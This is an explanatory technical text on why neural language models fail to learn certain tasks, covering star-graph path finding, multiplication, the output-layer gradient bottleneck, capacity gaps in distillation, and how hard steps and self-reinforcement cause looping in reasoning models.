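Parity is hard for the gradient-based methods that train neural networks. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so knowing all but one of the bits gives no clue to it. Researchers conjecture that the number of examples and computing steps needed to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the string. The proof that the star graph is hard to learn depends on this conjecture, and it explains little about graphs with short arms. With five nodes to an arm, the construction encodes only three bits, which allows eight possible strings, so something else must make the small graphs in the table difficult.

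Frydenlund's experiments suggest that shuffling the list of connections causes much of the failure. He trained small transformers and repeated each experiment 11 times. With the connections shuffled, no run of the standard model learned the task. When he kept the connections of each arm together and in order, every run succeeded on graphs with two arms, but only one of the 11 runs succeeded on graphs with five. When he also put the question before the graph, so that the model could use the goal while processing the connections, every run succeeded at every size he tried. Putting the question first did not help when the connections were shuffled.

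### Whether the star graph shows an optimization error

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted their training graphs perfectly, except on graphs with 20 arms. Under Bottou and Bousquet's formula, little of the failure would therefore count as optimization error. But many parameter settings fit the same training graphs. With some, the model traces the path, while with others it has only memorized the first node for each training graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the second outcome, in which the model picks a random neighbour of the centre on new graphs. The formula assumes a single best fit to the sample. When there are many, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches, and the line between estimation and optimization error is partly a matter of convention.

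More data does not remove the problem at the scales researchers have tried. Hu and colleagues used eight million examples for each graph shape, and the standard model still did no better than picking an arm at random. Frydenlund found a clearer sign of optimization error. He showed the model the same graph several times with different goals, which makes it harder to memorize a link between an irrelevant node and the answer. On graphs with three, four or five arms, the loss on new graphs then stayed level with the loss on training graphs, so the models were no longer memorizing, but all 33 runs still failed.

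There is also good reason to think a solution exists. Frydenlund wrote a program for the task in RASP, a small programming language whose programs correspond to transformers, which proves that some standard transformer can solve it. Hu and colleagues trained a model that solves the task with a six-layer network. When generating its answer, the network uses only the prompt and the path so far. It differs from the standard model mainly in how they trained it.

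Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training and suspect that it also affects writing that needs planning, such as a story whose ending depends on an early secret. They acknowledge that they have not shown this for ordinary text or very large models. Frydenlund is more doubtful. In some of his runs, a transformer that reads the whole prompt in both directions learned the shuffled task with teacher forcing, so teacher forcing alone does not make the task impossible. He expects similar trouble only where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled pieces. His results support this narrower view, because the standard model learned the task at every size once the question came first and the connections of each arm were in order. The star graph is still useful because its hard step is known exactly. Pipis and colleagues later used a random-walk version to study looping.

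### The middle digits of a product

An experiment on multiplication separates capacity from training more cleanly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After standard training on 80,800 problems and their answers, it got fewer than 1% of new products right. The researchers trained a second network of the same design with the written working for each problem, then removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. That network got 100% of new products right without writing any steps.

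The second network shows that two layers are enough. The first network got only about 1% of its training problems right, so it had not memorized them, and a lack of examples is not the main explanation. A twelve-layer network did no better, as one would expect if size was not the problem.

The loss on each digit shows where training stopped making progress. The network quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, and later learned the third from the right. It never learned the four middle digits, each of which depends on many parts of the problem. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten products of single digits, counting those that contribute through carrying. Training got stuck at a solution that lacked these long-range dependencies, although the network predicted about 81% of individual digits correctly.

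Bai and colleagues trained another network of the same size to also predict the running sum at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. With a suitable training signal, the network could therefore learn a solution. Larger models may make mistakes like GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 because their training also missed a solution they could represent, but the experiment does not test that.

### Learning to repeat one symbol

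*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses an even simpler task. Each sequence in its artificial language, SpamLang, is one randomly chosen symbol repeated, so after the first symbol, the model only has to copy it.

SpamLang was designed to study a language model's output layer, which turns a list of D numbers, the hidden state, into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The layer stores D numbers for every token. It computes a token's score by multiplying these numbers by the corresponding numbers in the hidden state and adding the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. V is usually far larger than D, so D numbers cannot produce every possible combination of V scores, and earlier research treated this as a limit on capacity. This limit doesn't matter for SpamLang, because a good solution exists for any vocabulary size as long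 as D is at least 2.

The proof represents each symbol by a different point on a circle of radius 1. When the hidden state points toward one symbol's point, that symbol gets a higher score than any other. Lengthening the hidden state increases the gap between the scores, which can bring that symbol's probability as close to 1 as desired. A transformer can also copy the previous symbol's identity into the hidden state, so the network can do the task almost perfectly.

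Spacing the 131,072 symbols evenly around a circle would work in theory but not in practice. The hidden state would need a length of about 4.6 billion to give the right symbol a probability of 99%, and the low-precision arithmetic common in training is too coarse to separate neighbouring points. But the models in this experiment had 576 dimensions, which is enough for a practical solution. If each symbol had a random vector of length 1, a hidden state of length 25 pointing in the right symbol's direction would give all the wrong symbols together a probability of only about three in a million.

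Godey and Artzi trained models on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, varying the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Each model had 106 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. With small vocabularies, the models learned the task at most learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each parameter update). As the vocabulary grew, the choice of learning rate mattered more, and eventually none of the rates they tried worked. Given one symbol to start from, a model with a 16,384-symbol vocabulary repeated it correctly, while a model with a 131,072-symbol vocabulary drifted to other symbols within a few steps. This is the reverse of looping, since the training text contains only repetition and the model fails to repeat.

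### The gradient at the output layer

Their explanation concerns the gradient, which is the set of numbers the training algorithm uses to adjust the model and reduce the loss. At the output layer, the gradient has one number for each token in the vocabulary. To reach the rest of the network, it has to pass back through the D dimensions of the hidden state. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of its norm, or length, was lost in this step in the widely used language models GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

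If the lost part of the gradient has 95% of the original length, the surviving part has 31%, and if the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. The surviving part is this long, rather than 1–5% of the original, because the two parts are at right angles, so their lengths combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. This fits the paper's other measurement, a similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the gradients before and after that part is lost, where 1 means the same direction.

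The output layer should discard more of the gradient as the vocabulary grows. With 576 dimensions, a randomly oriented output layer would preserve about 75% of the gradient's length for 1,024 symbols, but less than 7% for 131,072. Godey and Artzi also prove that, under mild conditions on the data, no update through a small output layer can change the scores in exactly the direction that would reduce the training loss fastest.

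The missing part of the gradient consists of changes to the scores that no adjustment of the hidden state could produce with the current output layer, so its absence is not a calculation error. The output layer's own parameters still receive an update based on the full gradient. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the missing part slows training in practice.

SpamLang only partly shows whether the gradient causes the failure, because models with larger vocabularies also got less training on each symbol. Training used 640,000 sequences. With 131,072 symbols, each one is the subject of about five sequences on average, and around 1,000 never appear. Godey and Artzi point out that each symbol still occurs about 300 times on average, but most of those occurrences are repeats within the same few sequences. The failure may therefore reflect short training as well as the gradient.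 Varying the number of dimensions while keeping the vocabulary fixed would have separated the two better.

A similar experiment used ordinary text to train eight models with the same main network of about two billion parameters, but with output layers restricted to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The least restricted model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the most restricted one had after 11 billion. The vocabulary and data were the same for every model, so differences in the training examples cannot explain the gap. But an output layer with 32 dimensions can also represent fewer distributions, so limited capacity could explain it. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that the gradient hinders training, but neither isolates its effect.

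### The capacity gap in distillation

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, concluded instead that a small student lacks the capacity to represent a solution that corresponds well to the largest teacher's. On ImageNet, they trained an 18-layer student with teachers of 18, 34 and 50 layers. As the teacher grew, its error rate fell from 30.2% to 23.9%, but the student's rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, students also disagreed more often with the largest teachers.

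The measurements show that larger teachers can be harder to copy, but they do not show that the student's limited capacity is the reason. If the student could not represent the teacher's predictions, it should have had trouble matching them on the training images too. For one CIFAR-10 student, disagreement on new images rose from 6.3% with the smallest teacher to 7.0% with the largest, but disagreement on the training images was 1.7% with both. For another student, disagreement rose on the training images as well, but only from 0.23% to 0.31%.

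On ImageNet, they measured each student's loss against its teacher's predictions and compared these losses across teachers. This loss is a cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the teacher's predictions plus the student's divergence from them, so it can rise from one teacher to the next without the student copying any worse. They also trained the students partly on the true labels, which could pull the students' predictions away from the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues avoided this by removing the true labels.

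The two studies are compatible. Stanton and colleagues show that a student can fail to match its teacher even when the two have equal capacity, but a large difference in capacity could still add to the problem. A small enough network cannot reproduce some larger ones, just as a trigram model cannot use a word outside its window. Most distilled language models fall between these two cases, so their poor copying could come from limited capacity or from training that missed a better solution. For example, either could explain the higher rate of looping in the smaller Qwen models.

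Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, distinguish problems of capacity from those caused by a teacher that is itself wrong. In their mathematical model, the true process depends on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks. They prove that strengthening this factor increases the student's error on the real task without changing how the student learns or how well it matches the teacher.

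They recommend measuring both errors. If the student matches the teacher but fails at the task, the problem is the teacher. If the student does not match the teacher, they attribute the failure to limited capacity. The experiment with identical networks shows that this second diagnosis can be wrong outside their model. That student failed to match its teacher even though it had enough capacity by construction, so enlarging it would have been the wrong remedy.

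### What "could represent" leaves open

Even a hundred failed training runs do not prove that a model cannot represent a solution, because training may have missed one that exists. A claim that a model is too small therefore needs a proof, like the one for trigram models, or at least a careful search with several training methods. Showing that a solution exists is easier, since it takes only one working set of parameters.

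An existence proof may also concern a different network from the one that failed. Frydenlund's simplest programs for the star graph need more layers as the arms get longer, so they do not prove that a six-layer model can handle arms of any length. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by finding a solution in a network of the same design as the one that failed.

A two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers if it does nothing else, but a language model has to represent multiplication along with grammar, facts and everything else in its training text. Even if each task has a solution on its own, one set of parameters may not be able to hold them all.

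A solution may also exist but be too hard to reach to matter in practice. The identical student found its teacher's solution only when it started more than a quarter of the way there, which was possible only because the researchers already had the solution. If no practical training method can find a solution from a random start, a developer may do better to use a larger model, even though the smaller one had enough capacity. Calling the failure an optimization error is still informative because it means changing the training signal might work where adding parameters would not. In the multiplication experiment, a two-layer network with a better signal succeeded where a twelve-layer network failed.

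## How a hard step loses probability to an easy one

A model that cannot find the right arm of a star graph follows an arbitrary one, so with five arms it still reaches the goal about one time in five. When the next step is hard, a reasoning model can instead restate the problem, recheck an earlier result or start again, and its training text contains many examples of each. Pipis and colleagues show how a model can come to favour such an easy step over every step that makes progress, even though its teacher usually made progress. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, the model loops.

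This mechanism has been called risk aversion due to hardness of learning. An action is called progress-making if it moves towards the goal, like writing the next line of a proof, and cyclic if it returns to something the model has already visited or said.

### Splitting probability among actions the model cannot tell apart

Suppose a learner meets n equally common kinds of context. Each kind has its own correct but hard action, and one easy action is available in all of them. In the training text, the hard action comes next with probability 1 − p and the easy action with probability p. The learner cannot tell the kinds of context apart, so it must give the same probabilities in all of them. According to Proposition 3.1 in the paper, the learner with the lowest loss gives the easy action probability p and each of the n hard actions probability (1 − p)/n.

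To prove this, let q₀ be the probability that the learner gives to the easy action and qᵢ the probability it gives to hard action i. In contexts of kind i, the average loss is −p log q₀ − (1 − p) log qᵢ. Averaging over the n kinds gives:

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot lower it. The ratio of an action's weight in the formula to its probability must therefore be the same number μ for every action, so q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). Probabilities must sum to 1, and these sum to 1/μ, so μ = 1. Therefore q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The loss is convex, so there is no other minimum.

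Counting gives the same answer. Across all contexts, the easy action makes up a share p of the training text and each hard action makes up (1 − p)/n. A learner that cannot use the context does best by matching these overall frequencies.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the probability of the correct action falls from 0.7 to 0.14, while that of the easy action stays at 0.3. All of the lost 0.56 goes to the four wrong actions. Greedy decoding from the learned model therefore always takes the easy action, whereas from the training distribution it would always take the correct one.

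| Hard actions the model confuses (n) | Probability of the correct action | Greedy choice when p = 0.3 | Added loss at this decision (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Correct action | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | One of the two hard actions | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.23 | Easy action | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.14 | Easy action | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | Easy action | 1.61 |

The easy action is the most likely one whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which at p = 0.3 means three or more hard actions. If the training text contained the easy action only 1% of the time, the model would have to confuse at least 100 hard actions. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is why many instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models learn from more direct answers, which seldom restate or backtrack, so p is small.

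The added loss at n = 5 is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.14) = 0.7 × ln 5 ≈ 1.13 nats. The easy action adds nothing because its probability is right. With one such decision per 1,000 tokens and no other errors, the average loss rises by only 0.0011 nats per token, but greedy decoding fails at every such decision.

### A random walk with a way back

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues added a start node to the star graph task and connected it only to the root, the node at the centre of the star. They also replaced the direct path in the training examples with a random walk. From each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

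G(5,5) denotes a graph with five arms of five nodes each, counting the root. The direct route from start to goal takes five steps, while a random walk with these probabilities takes between 16 and 17 on average. Jumping back is easy to learn, because the model only has to copy the start node from the prompt. Moving forward is easy at every node except the root, where the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. In the original star graph experiments, standard next-token training usually failed to teach that step.

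A student whose choice depends only on the current node might divide the 0.7 evenly among the five arms, giving each 0.14. Under greedy decoding, this student moves from the start to the root, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. At the root it jumps back, because 0.3 is more than 0.14, and it repeats these two moves forever.

A transformer can use the whole history of the walk, so it need not behave this way. Pipis and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters from random weights on 2 million walks, then tested it on new graphs. The results here come from the corrected version of their paper, from October 2026.

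On G(5,5), the transformer moved back and forth between the start and the root under greedy decoding, whereas a perfect copy of the training distribution would have gone straight to the goal. After a while the model stopped doing this and followed one arm to the end, but its choice of arm was essentially arbitrary, and accuracy stayed near the 20% expected by chance.

Pipis and colleagues attribute the escape to the transformer's use of the earlier walk. The proposition would not predict the escape, since a jump back gives the model no new information about the arms. One likely reason for it is that long runs of resets are rare in the training data. The chance that a walk's first ten visits to the root all end in a jump back is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so this happens in roughly a dozen of the 2 million walks. The training data therefore contains almost no examples of what should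 follow such a run.

In a second version of the task, the training walks sometimes explore wrong arms. At the root, the walk takes the correct arm with probability 0.5, a wrong arm with probability 0.2 in total, and the jump back with probability 0.3. A walk that reaches the end of a wrong arm returns to the start. A student that cannot tell the arms apart would again give each one 0.14, because the arms still share a probability of 0.7.

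With exploration, greedy accuracy on G(5,5) fell almost to zero, well below chance. The model tended to move back and forth between the start and the root, then end its output without entering any arm. Exploration also weakens the training signal for picking the correct arm. Because the teacher sometimes takes the wrong arms too, a student that gives every arm a probability of 0.14 has an added loss of 0.43 nats at the root, compared with 1.13 without exploration.

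### Shorter arms and smaller networks

G(5,3) also has five arms and the same reset probability, but each arm has only three nodes, counting the root. The 12-layer model learned this task almost perfectly and gave the correct arm more probability than the others. It sometimes jumped back a few times before moving on, especially when the training walks included exploration. Both graphs have five options at the root, so a choice among five is not enough to cause persistent looping, and the model must also be unable to tell the options apart.

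Pipis and colleagues attribute the difficulty on G(5,5) to optimization, since the network is large enough to represent a solution. To test whether limited capacity has a similar effect, they trained networks of three sizes on G(5,3) without exploration. They also raised the number of possible node labels from 30 to 50, which made the task harder for the smaller networks.

| Layers | Parameters | Average returns from root to start, greedy decoding | Accuracy |
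|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 52.96 | 5.55% with greedy decoding |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.35 | 27.6–35.3%, depending on temperature |
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | Near 100% |

Shrinking the network brought back the looping on a task that the large network handles easily. As with other failed training runs, this does not prove that the smaller networks lack the capacity for the task. Besides having difficulty choosing an arm, the one-layer network often made a more basic error at higher temperatures by moving between unconnected nodes.

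Under the proposition, the easy action, the jump back, should also keep its probability of 0.3, but the smaller networks gave it more. At the root, its probability averaged 0.745 in the one-layer network and 0.472 in the two-layer network. These averages give more weight to walks that loop, because they visit the root more often. When each walk counts equally, the averages are 0.532 and 0.356. The 12-layer network averaged 0.286 either way.

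The large network had a milder form of this bias on G(5,5) with exploration. Pipis and colleagues examined 500 of its greedy walks and found that it assigned the jump back a probability above 0.3 on 94% of its visits to the root, with an average of about 0.35. The correction to the paper changed their observations about this bias. They suspect that the bias comes from networks' known preference for simple patterns, since the jump back is common and easy, and they also found the bias early in training, but they have not tested this explanation.

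The overestimate matters most for the smallest network. If a network gives the jump back a probability above one half, greedy decoding jumps back even when all the remaining probability is on the correct arm. The capacity experiment therefore shows a second way the easy action can become the most likely one, which is by taking probability directly from the hard action.

### What partial information changes

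Proposition 3.1 assumes that the learner has no information about which hard action is right. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that when several situations look the same to an agent learning by imitation, the best it can do is copy the teacher's average behaviour across them. Averaging the teacher's choices over n contexts gives exactly the proposition's probabilities.

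In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only a short distance. The student learns to go left or right with equal probability until one end comes into view, then head straight for the goal. A student that can see further spends less of its time guessing.

The star graph offers no such gradual improvement. A model that traces an arm back from the goal but loses track one node before the root still cannot tell which arm to enter. Complete confusion is therefore a reasonable assumption there, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that models that fail the task learn to give all the first nodes equal probability. In mathematics, a student is more likely to have partial knowledge. For example, it may be able to rule out three of five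 lemmas without knowing which of the other two to apply.

A partial clue about the correct arm can be enough for the model to move forward. Suppose its best guess has a chance b of being right, and its probabilities reflect this. The model then gives that arm probability (1 − p)b, and under greedy decoding it moves forward only if this is more than p. At p = 0.3, b has to exceed 0.43. A model that has ruled out three of the five arms gives the other two 0.35 each, so it moves forward, and it picks the correct arm half the time.

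If b is 0.4, however, the best guess gets 0.28, so the model jumps back. The guess would have been right twice as often as chance, but greedy decoding never picks it. A model can therefore loop even when it has learned something useful about the hard step. The brief loops on G(5,3) fit this pattern, because the model ranked the correct arm above the other arms but often ranked the jump back higher.

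"Risk aversion" describes the student's behaviour, but the calculation doesn't weigh risks. Averaging can also make a student reckless. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, one door always gives 1 point to anyone who enters the right code, while the other doors open freely. One of the free doors gives 2 points and the rest take away 2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. With four doors in total, a student without this knowledge opens one of the three free doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It never tries the safe door because the teacher never did. The student on the star graph looks cautious because its teacher jumps back 30% of the time.

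In these examples, the student lacks information that the teacher has. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap disappears if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on its extra observations. The star graph meets this condition because the prompt contains the whole graph. The student averages over contexts there because it has not learned to tell them apart, so a change in training could remove the problem.

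Frydenlund showed that fairly small changes can do this. In one experiment, he trained models to find the path to a random node on the arm, instead of always the node at the end. The models then learned the original task on small graphs, although this and his other methods worked less well as the graphs grew. So whether a step is hard depends partly on the other examples in the training data.

### From graph steps to reasoning steps

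On the graph, each action is a single token. A step of reasoning is usually a phrase or a sentence, so Pipis and colleagues treat it as a chunk of tokens. The log-probability of a chunk is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so next-token training also fits the probabilities of whole chunks. If a model confuses the right next step with several others, that step's probability should be split among them, while an easy restatement keeps its full probability. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the proposition applies directly to chunks.

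This is correct for the probabilities of chunks, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suppose five possible next steps all begin with "Let" and the restatement begins with "Wait". The model gives "Let" 0.7 and "Wait" 0.3, so greedy decoding starts a new step, possibly the wrong one, instead of going back. On the graph, every arm begins with a different node, so the model chooses among arms and decides whether to go back at the same token. For the mechanism to work in text as described, the confusable steps have to differ early enough that no opening they share is more likely than the restatement.

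A hard step can also lose to an easy one because its probability is divided among more wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different expressions for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. Suppose a teacher moves forward 70% of the time, split evenly among five wordings, and restates the problem 30% of the time in one fixed phrase. Under greedy decoding, both the teacher and a student that copied it perfectly would restate the problem, without any learning error. But QwQ-32B rarely loops under greedy decoding, so competition between wordings cannot by itself explain why its students loop more.

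The proposition also predicts that a model will be uncertain at a hard step, spreading its probability over many options, but much of the measured difference between students and teachers does not fit this pattern. In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher on mathematics problems. The student was often uncertain at connecting words and choices of strategy, as predicted, but at many intermediate results it confidently wrote something to which the teacher gave low probability. The tokens where the student was most uncertain captured 39.1% of the total training signal from the teacher, hardly more than the 35.9% captured by tokens chosen at random.

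*TIP* (2026), another study of distillation, includes an example of a confident student repeating itself. The teacher gave a probability of 49.9% to substituting the number 2, which would have advanced the solution, and 30.3% to repeating the variable k from the problem, close to the proportions at the root of the graph. The student gave k 99.8%. If it had only been unable to choose the number, k should have stayed near 30%. Almost all the probability went to the easy option instead, a more extreme version of what happened with the jump back in the smallest network.

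Reasoning also involves more hard decisions than the star graph does. If someone corrected the model's choice at the root of a star graph, the model would almost always reach the goal. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tried a similar correction with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a four-billion-parameter teacher, which preferred different tokens at about 14% of positions. On problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did, they replaced one of the student's tokens with the teacher's and let the student continue. The student then succeeded only 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it tried again from the same point without the replacement.

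On a random set of problems, about 408 replacements per solution raised the student's accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. About a quarter as many replacements, at randomly chosen disagreements, gave half of this gain. If each solution had depended on a single decisive token, we would expect a quarter of the replacements to give about a quarter of the gain. These results make it unlikely that a typical student differs from its teacher at only one important decision. However, Li and colleagues measured correct answers rather than loops, so a loop could still begin at one hard step.

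Part of their data fits the proposition well. At about 63% of the disagreements, the teacher's preferred token was the student's second or third choice. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it goes wrong once another token overtakes the teacher's choice, even if that choice still ranks near the top.

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet identify every possible action in a real solution and measure its probability. But in a real trace they examined, the teacher gave much more probability to progress than the student did. Frydenlund warns against using graph search as a substitute for other kinds of search, because the difficulty may come from details of the artificial task. His warning applies mainly to claims about which steps will be hard for a language model. Once a model cannot tell the options apart, the probability calculation is the same whatever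 the reason.

There is some independent evidence that loops in reasoning models begin where progress is hard. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found that models usually began to repeat statements after reaching an impasse. They also grouped sentences with similar internal representations and treated each group as a node in a graph. The model's path through this graph started to cycle before the text repeated word for word.

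However, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, and they concluded that limited capacity is not the cause. Their overall figures combine two kinds of loop that change differently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4% of answers at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, while loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, statement loops also fell, from 44.9% at 7 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. The decline in statement loops is therefore compatible with limited capacity playing a role. The rise in digit loops does not fit this mechanism, and Duan and colleagues attribute those loops to the long written-out calculations that these tasks require.

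## How errors repeat and grow over a long output

A model that makes one wrong choice at the root of a star graph wastes a single trip. It loops only if it makes the same choice again when it returns to the root. Pipis and colleagues found that transformers tend to repeat the choice even when it is not hard to learn. Once a text has started to repeat, the repetition makes further repetition more likely. On long tasks, ordinary mistakes can also add up without any loop.

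### Small preferences that persist

Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to remove the hard step from the star graph task. Each walk now follows one of the five arms, chosen at random, from the root to its end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the root and tries again. At the root, the model now only has to give each arm a probability of 0.2, rather than predict which arm leads to the goal.

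The trained transformer came close, with errors of roughly 0.05 in either direction. When it sampled its moves, it reached the goal about 99% of the time, but under greedy decoding its accuracy was 44.43%. To measure looping, the researchers recorded how many times each walk entered its most visited arm. Under greedy decoding, this count averaged 11.84 over 4,000 test graphs. A walk that chose evenly and independently at every visit would average about 2.1.

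Such small errors cause loops because they are correlated over time. The transformer's first choice was the same in 80.46% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with the 20% expected from independent choices among five arms. If the errors changed at random between visits, a different arm would often rank highest, and greedy decoding would soon try them all.

Copying its earlier choice from the walk cannot fully explain why the model takes the same arm again. Its second choice also stayed the same at 60.29% of consecutive visits, and the model could not have copied that choice because greedy decoding never writes it. If the model were only copying, the order of the other four arms would be arbitrary each time, and second choices would agree only about 25% of the time. The network must therefore consistently favor particular arms in a given graph.

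This mechanism needs a learning error, but a tiny one is enough, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small its lead. The decoding rule is also partly responsible, since a model that gave all five options exactly equal probabilities would loop too if the program always broke the tie in the same way.

In another version, the training walks favour arms they have not tried. Once a walk has visited an arm, that arm's probability drops by 0.1, and the unvisited arms share the difference. After one failed attempt, the tried arm has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each, a gap that errors of about 0.05 rarely reverse. A transformer trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never entered the same arm twice. Its first choice never stayed the same between consecutive visits, and its second choice stayed the same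 only 23.98% of the time. The network can therefore learn to switch arms when the training distribution clearly favours untried ones.

### Returning to an option that has failed

OpenThinker3-1.5B similarly repeated a mistake on a competition problem that asked how many eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. After reaching this contradiction, it started again and repeated the same mistake several times.

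The student's teacher, QwQ-32B, corrected the mistake in all five greedy attempts when it continued from the first contradiction. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 judge them. The teacher recovered in all 50 and the student in 19. This gap is much larger than a slight preference among equally good options would produce.

Pipis and colleagues built another variant of the graph task in which a hard choice and persistent errors occur together. The graph has ten arms. At the root, the teacher takes the correct arm with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong arms with probability 0.125. It never takes the other five.

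A student that cannot tell the ten arms apart gives each a probability of 0.1. Suppose it tries a wrong arm and returns to the root. It can now recognise the arm that just failed, and in the training walks the teacher re-enters such an arm with probability 0.125. The student does not know which of the other nine arms is correct, so it splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among them, giving each about 0.097. Greedy decoding picks the most probable arm, so the student goes back to the one that failed.

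The student's estimate for the failed arm is exactly right. The learning error is in the estimate for the correct arm, which should be 0.5. In the experiment, greedy accuracy was 15.0%. Walks entered their most visited arm 16.89 times on average, whereas a perfect copy of the teacher would take the correct arm at once. The first choice stayed the same at 94.58% of consecutive visits. The calculation fits these results, but Pipis and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation.

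### How repetition strengthens itself

In two looping solutions by OpenThinker3-1.5B, the next-token probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began. As the text repeated, the highest probability at each step rose towards 1. Pipis and colleagues call this rise a catalyst for looping because it makes a loop harder to leave, regardless of what started it.

They reproduced the effect in the earlier graph task, where the correct arm is hard to find and the teacher jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. They replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only go back and forth between the start and the root. In most greedy walks, the model's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 over successive visits to the root. Without the looping examples, it stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

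A model that had learned this training distribution perfectly would also become more confident with each round trip. A round trip from the start to the root and back has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary training walk and is certain in a looping walk. Each one therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If the probability of a looping walk starts at one in a thousand, the correct probability of another jump back is 0.30 on the first visit to the root, 0.60 on the fifth and 0.96 on the seventh.

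So the rising confidence is not in itself a learning error. The learning error matters because it makes the model return to the root so often. Even when sampling, a perfect copy would jump back six times in a row in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary walks.

Combined with a learning error, the looping examples raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 at a temperature of 0.2 and cut accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%. In the task with five equally good arms, it took 1% of looping examples to produce a similar rise in confidence. The average probability of the most visited arm then grew from 0.209 at the first visit to 0.797 at the tenth. The same examples had no effect on the model trained to avoid visited arms, because it had no loop to strengthen.

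A better model can also get stuck in a loop when it continues a repetitive text. Later in the solution about eight-digit numbers, the student kept rechecking the same few sums. When QwQ-32B continued from that point, it got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy attempts, although it had recovered easily from the earlier contradiction. It may have kept repeating because the text was already muddled, or because it has learning errors of its own. In either case, comparing the two models only after a loop is well established could hide the difference between them that started the loop.

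### Circles in meaning before circles in words

Duan and colleagues looked for the cause of this persistence inside the network. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most of the attention went to the first tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern the researchers call V-shaped. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model attends mainly to the repeated text, which makes another round more likely. The network's internal states for the same token also became almost identical from one round to the next.

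The attention pattern can explain why a loop lasts, but only once some text has already repeated. In loops of repeated statements, the meaning starts to repeat before the exact wording does. Just before the exact repetition, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common and received an unusually large share of attention.

Duan and colleagues used the internal states to build an early warning system and tested it on eight models. It warned of 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition. It also gave false alarms on 24–34% of solutions that did not loop. Because the warnings came so early, these loops are unlikely to begin with word-for-word copying.

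Loops of digits can also start from correct output. The correct result of a long calculation may contain a long run of zeros or a repeating decimal, which fills the recent text with repetition before the model has made any error. Self-reinforcement can then keep the model repeating digits when it should stop.

### Self-conditioning on earlier mistakes

Earlier mistakes can cause new ones even when the text does not repeat. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

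The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. So one mistake did not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

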